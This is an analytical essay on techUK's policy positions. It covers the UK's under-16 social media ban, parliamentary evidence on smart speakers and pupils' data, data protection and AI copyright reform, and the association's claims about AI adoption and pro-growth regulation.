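techUK's *Children Online* (2026), published the same day, sets out the argument in full. It describes social media as an incoherent category, because messaging, livestreaming and recommended content also appear in games and educational tools. A game that pairs children with strangers for unmoderated voice chat is riskier than a closed school platform, although users interact on both. techUK therefore wanted the rules to depend on a service's features and whether children use it, with Ofcom judging how dangerous each feature is in context. It accepted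 harder rules on messages from strangers and live image-sharing. It also wanted new duties for AI companions that encourage emotional dependence, but not for AI tutors, and age checks matched to the risk of what the user wants to see.

Much of this is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Walker's 2018 warning that regulation could become a barrier to new companies. techUK now wanted the same expectations for every service with the relevant features, whatever its size. That would close a loophole, since some very harmful sites are small, but it could also impose on start-ups the costs Walker had worried about. Ofcom could reduce those costs by asking less of low-risk services.

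The government announced the ban on 15 June. Three days later, in *Beyond the Announcement*, techUK's head of digital regulation, Samiah Anderson (2026), said the association would not "relitigate" the decision but would press for answers on how the ban would work. Her main concern was that children would move to anonymous forums and offshore sites beyond Ofcom's practical reach. Those who got round the ban by posing as adults would also lose the Act's protections for children.

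techUK has a commercial reason to make this argument, as some of its members stand to lose users. But the UK Safer Internet Centre (2026), which works with children and schools, also saw a clear risk that a ban on its own would push some young people into less regulated spaces. The evidence is still thin. techUK cites early Australian data showing that many under-16s kept their access after a similar ban. This shows that enforcement is difficult, but it does not show that the children who lost access went somewhere worse.

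Rachel Coldicutt, a researcher who has worked in online safety since 2000, shares the worry about displacement but reaches a conclusion less comfortable for industry. In *Why can’t the UK make good online safety policy?*, Coldicutt (2026) argues that ministers find it easier to interfere in the lives of millions of children than to pass effective product safety laws for a handful of companies.

Nine in ten parents backed a ban in the government's consultation, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). The government set out its final decision in December in DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026). From 26 May 2027, services in scope must use highly effective age checks to keep out under-16s. The ban covers platforms where users can view other users' content and that have either an infinite feed or persuasive features, such as displayed likes, alongside prominent ways to interact. The government expects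 this to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Discord, but not messaging apps or educational services.

Ministers rejected techUK's conclusion but used a similar method, defining the ban by features. They did not accept that Ofcom should weigh those features service by service. Ofcom will publish the list of banned services, but ministers set the criteria. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) explains that they can do this by regulation, under a power that Parliament added to the Act in April. In 2021 Walker had welcomed a proposal to limit ministers' powers over the regime.

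Further regulations, due by May 2027, will restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on every service that offers these features, including games. techUK had accepted tougher rules on much of this. Companies will be able to win exemptions only after satisfying the government that children can use the features safely.

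## Data, AI adoption and competitiveness

On 19 July 2022, while the Online Safety Bill was before Parliament, Walker gave evidence to MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee about connected technology such as smart speakers, internet-linked cars and school software (*Connected tech*, 2022). He appeared with three witnesses who were warier of the technology than he was: Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch; Lulu Shi of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies technology in schools; and Leonie Tanczer of University College London, who studies how abusive partners use smart devices.

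### Smart speakers and personal choice

Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked Walker whether he would disconnect his smart speaker after hearing Carlo and Shi explain why they did not own one. Walker said no, because such devices have to comply with data protection law. Brennan replied that the outgoing Information Commissioner had told the committee she did not trust the devices and would advise people not to have them at home. Walker doubted that this was the regulator's current advice. He thought MPs should focus on how to regulate a technology instead of assuming that it "cannot be made to work", and he called owning a smart speaker a matter of personal choice.

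Carlo pointed out that a speaker or doorbell camera also records visitors, relatives and neighbours, who have not chosen it. When another MP said that the devices listen all the time, Walker replied that they listen when somebody activates them. He did not address Carlo's earlier evidence to the committee that whistleblowers from Amazon and Apple had described devices switching on by accident and staff hearing the recordings.

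techUK had also argued that companies have a commercial reason to protect privacy. Carlo answered that their commercial reason is to be trusted, which is different. A company can earn trust through marketing and a well-written policy while it collects as much data as before. She is right that the incentive only works if customers can tell the difference, and she said that even she, who examines these products professionally, could not be confident where the data went.

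### Pupils' data

Walker mainly argued that data collection is neither good nor bad in itself, and that legal rules should depend on what the data is for. His fullest example was school software. A teacher may need to know that a particular pupil is struggling, and a developer may need results from many pupils to find out whether a change to the product helped them learn. Walker was comfortable with both uses, but suggested that "you might say" a recruitment company should not see someone's school data when they are in their twenties.

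Clive Efford, another Labour MP, asked whether Walker himself would say so. "I think there are risks," Walker replied, adding that somebody needed to explore them and reach a decision. Efford had to ask again before Walker agreed that he would be concerned if choices made in adolescence affected a person's later chances. Walker had been similarly hesitant with the peers in 2018.

Shi agreed that purpose matters but had two objections. Removing names from data often fails to protect people, because they can be identified by matching one dataset with another. And once a company holds the data, the pupil has lost control of it, whatever the original purpose was. She recalled a Human Rights Watch study of around 160 education products, in which about 90% passed data to third parties or gave them access to it. Pupils also have no real choice, because refusing the software may mean missing the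 lesson.

Walker's test still holds despite these objections, but they show how much it depends on enforcement. UK data protection law already requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and limits its reuse. But it is hard to find out, perhaps ten years later, that a company has broken the rule. Carlo thought the ICO, the data protection regulator, had a massive workload and needed more resources to investigate.

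Walker also asked the committee to check whether the laws on competition, data protection and online harm worked together, or whether Parliament was "layering on too much complexity". Overlapping laws burden companies, but Tanczer described a problem that simplifying them would not solve. A product security bill dealt with encryption and technical flaws, while the typical abuser uses the device's built-in remote controls. Walker thought better policing and support for victims would sometimes help more than another rule for technology companies. Tanczer wanted both, and in particular an enforceable right to move one's data to another provider.

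Walker mentioned workplaces and AI only in passing, in his opening answer.

### Reforming data protection

Ministers were planning to loosen data protection law at the time, which Carlo called "an act of madness". Their bill lapsed at the 2024 election. Labour replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in June 2025.

techUK's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, a briefing for parliamentarians, supported most of it. The Bill listed "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and safeguarding children, for which an organisation could use personal data without first weighing its own interests against those of the people concerned. This is close to Walker's purpose test, although the list only names acceptable purposes and he had also wanted to identify unacceptable ones. techUK asked ministers to consider adding work to reduce bias in AI systems.

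The association also welcomed more automated decision-making in low-risk cases, with a right to challenge significant decisions and have a human look at them. It classed estimating whether someone's credit application would succeed as low-risk, and reviewing a mortgage as significant. The line is hard to draw, because a bad estimate may also have a significant effect if it puts someone off applying for credit.

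techUK was disappointed that the Bill would not let the technology secretary set strategic priorities for the ICO or comment on its codes. This position is hard to reconcile with Walker's support in 2021 for limiting ministers' powers over Ofcom. techUK made the fair point that other regulators work under similar arrangements without losing their autonomy, but the same briefing called for a digital identity regulator independent of ministers. The members' aims for each regulator seem to explain these positions better than any general view of independence.

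### AI and copyright

The longest parliamentary argument over the Bill was about copyright, which its original text did not cover. The government had been consulting on whether to let AI developers train their models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Many musicians, writers and publishers objected that this reversed the normal rule, under which anyone who wants to copy a work must ask first. They also said an opt-out would not much help people who cannot find out which works a developer has copied. Baroness Kidron, who had questioned Walker in 2018, led attempts in the Lords to make developers disclose this.

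techUK wrote to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that the Bill was "the wrong legislative vehicle". It wanted ministers to have time to study the consultation responses, and said that technology companies and rights holders should sit down together to find solutions.

The Commons rejected the disclosure amendments. The Act instead required ministers to publish a report on AI and copyright, and an economic impact assessment, within nine months. It did not change the existing copyright rules, whose specific exception for copying works to analyse them by computer covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence, though it can train the model abroad instead.

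It was reasonable to say that a data bill was a poor place to rewrite copyright law. But delay favoured developers, who had already copied a great deal, because owners who did not know what had been taken could hardly negotiate a price for it. Parliament could have first required developers to disclose what they had copied, and decided later whether they needed permission.

### AI first, but no single winner

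Walker made his fullest case for AI adoption on 4 March 2025, at a hearing on the government's industrial strategy, its long-term plan for growth. The Business and Trade Committee's *Industrial strategy* (2025) records him telling MPs that ministers were "absolutely right" to concentrate on AI, which he called "the transformational bit at the moment". But he did not want them to focus on AI alone. AI depends on data centres, networks and skilled people, so he thought investment, skills, infrastructure, research, trade and trusted regulation had to advance together.

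Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, asked where in the technology sector AI would achieve most. Walker would not choose, and said techUK would resist any call to "pick a winner". He later listed what government should do, which the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called "a huge list".

This position is defensible, since officials are often bad at predicting which technology will succeed. But Walker also had little freedom to answer, because the other witnesses came from techUK members (the chip designer Arm, Vodafone and the quantum computing company Riverlane) and each argued for their own field. Arm's Peter Stephens said the UK was offering semiconductors £1 billion over ten years, against $53 billion in the United States. A government with that little to spend has to choose, and the eventual plan for the sector named six "frontier technologies". Walker's one stated preference was for fast-growing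 companies in any field.

### The figures he gave

Walker said techUK had polled about 250 of its members, of whom 77% were optimistic about the UK technology sector and 70% about the economy. The percentages are correct, but Public First's *techUK Poll* (2025), the consultancy's report on the survey, describes the respondents as 250 senior decision makers in UK technology companies and does not say they were members. Walker also said small firms were "a bit less optimistic", and 59% of them were optimistic about the economy. The gap was wider on the government's performance, which 67% of large firms rated as good, compared with 38% of smaller ones.

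Walker's most important figure, and his least secure, is a prediction he attributed to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, that widespread use of AI could raise productivity by half a percentage point by 2028-29. He did not name the publication. City AM's *UK economy nearly a third smaller thanks to ‘catastrophically bad’ productivity slowdown* reports an OBR estimate with the same figure and date, which is that government borrowing could be over £40 billion lower by 2028-29 if annual productivity growth were half a point higher. That estimate is about how faster growth would affect the public finances, not whether AI will produce it. Walker may have had another document in mind, but unless one is found, his figure should not be cited as an OBR forecast.

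Eight months later, the OBR published its view that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). That is a larger gain than Walker claimed, but the OBR called it highly uncertain. It also expected most of the gain in the second half of the decade, whereas Walker had spoken of opportunities "quite close at hand". AI has advanced quickly since then, so the gains could come sooner, though companies still have to reorganise their work to get them.

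When asked to score his optimism about the economy over the next five to ten years, Walker said seven out of ten. Stephens said eight, and the other two said ten if the country acted well. Walker gave government departments about six out of ten for working together. He said techUK sometimes seemed to know more about what each department was doing than the departments did. techUK's account of the hearing, *Now is the time to act*, leaves out both scores.

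### Why companies move abroad

Walker said that Britain's universities and clusters of expertise attract technology companies, and that companies that leave usually do so for access to capital. A young company can start on a modest sum but needs far more to expand worldwide, and Britain has fewer investors who can provide that much. American markets are deeper, and investors there may expect a faster return if the company moves closer to them.

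The explanation is plausible, but the company witnesses gave it little support. Steve Brierley, Riverlane's founder, said that skills and long-term government commitments would keep the company in Britain. Stephens talked about engineers, and Paul Morris of Vodafone talked about the return on investment. None of their companies had left Britain, so they were not the best people to ask. Brierley did say that in quantum computing, every £1 the government spent as a customer had brought in about £10 of private investment, because investors could see there was a willing buyer.

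Walker's remedies included the Mansion House reforms, which aim to get pension funds to invest more in growing companies, and a "concierge service" to guide promising firms through regulation.

### People without digital skills

Adoption also depends on whether people can use the technology. Walker told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 18 April 2023 that about 90% of digitally excluded people were 55 or older (*Digital exclusion and the cost of living*, 2023). He distinguished between the basic skills people need for daily life, the skills most jobs require and advanced technical skills. He also said that the problem had no clear owner in government and that the responsible department had no budget for it.

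Walker proposed a tax credit for small firms that train their staff, because such firms tend to underinvest in training. Liz Williams of FutureDotNow, a business coalition on workplace skills, warned that a broad incentive would miss the basic skills people most lacked. Just under 60% of the workforce could not do all 20 of the digital tasks that government and industry consider essential for work.

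Walker also said that ChatGPT could greatly reduce the human work needed to write code, which was a good prediction for April 2023. He concluded that people would have to keep learning throughout their lives, and agreed that someone who copes today could be excluded later.

### Regulation for growth

In May 2025 techUK made ten recommendations to regulators in *Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation*. The paper calls good regulation "a vital enabler" of trust and investment, and asks for a shared "growth mindset" between regulators and industry, more support for innovation and better exchange of information. It cites a government estimate that complying with regulation could cost businesses as much as 3–4% of GDP, or around £70 billion a year. The two figures do not quite match, because £70 billion is less than 3% of recent GDP, and neither includes the benefits of the rules.

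techUK also said that technology leaders regarded regulation as one of the most significant barriers to growth, and cited its poll of 250 decision makers. In Public First's results, 27% named the amount of regulation as a weakness of operating in the UK. It came fourth, behind energy costs (52%), tax (42%) and interest rates. Large firms were also much keener than small ones to simplify the rules on new technology, by 48% to 33%. This doesn't sit easily with Walker's old warning that heavy rules protect established companies, although large firms may simply deal with more regulators.

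According to techUK's *Pro-Growth Regulation Report Launch* (2025), panellists at the launch acknowledged that some investors benefit from high barriers to entry, while the wider economy benefits from competition. A regulator that adopts a growth mindset therefore still has to decide whose growth to promote. Julie Dawson of the digital identity company Yoti said that firms testing products in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) can finish without knowing whether they are likely to get approval.

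The data, communications, competition and financial regulators had run a pilot that gave innovators free joint advice, which addressed the overlapping laws Walker had complained about in 2022. Kate Jones, who leads the regulators' voluntary forum, said in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch* (2025) that all four wanted a next phase but were still considering how to fund it. By October, the government had committed to carrying out most of techUK's ten recommendations, a commitment techUK welcomed in its *HMT Regulation Action Plan*.

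### Getting businesses to use AI

techUK's forecasts for AI have been bolder than the OBR's. After Walker's hearing in March 2025 it cited research suggesting that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. techUK's *Agentic AI*, an article on AI systems that carry out tasks for themselves, puts the potential at £550 billion by 2035 and calls adoption "an urgent economic priority".

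Actual use of AI is more modest. techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* reports that 39% of digital and technology firms use at least one AI technology, compared with 25% of firms across the economy. techUK has agreed to support a programme that collects examples of successful AI use and shares them with other companies. Its members sell AI tools, so it has an interest in wider adoption.

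Public First's *techUK Policy Conference* (2026) reports a survey of 275 technology firms and 256 other firms, conducted in February and March. Among firms outside the technology sector, 33% named high upfront costs as a barrier to adopting new technology, 31% named security and privacy, and 25% named uncertain returns. Market pressure drove adoption more than government policy did. Of the technology firms, 45% had considered moving investment or operations abroad, though a firm can consider moving without intending to do so. More technology firms said operating in the UK had become easier over the past year (47%) than said it had become harder (27%).

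When Keir Starmer announced his resignation as prime minister in June 2026, techUK asked the next government to keep the ten-year plan for the sector. By then, ministers had carried out 60% of the plan's commitments and partly carried out another 35%, according to techUK's *The Industrial Strategy*.
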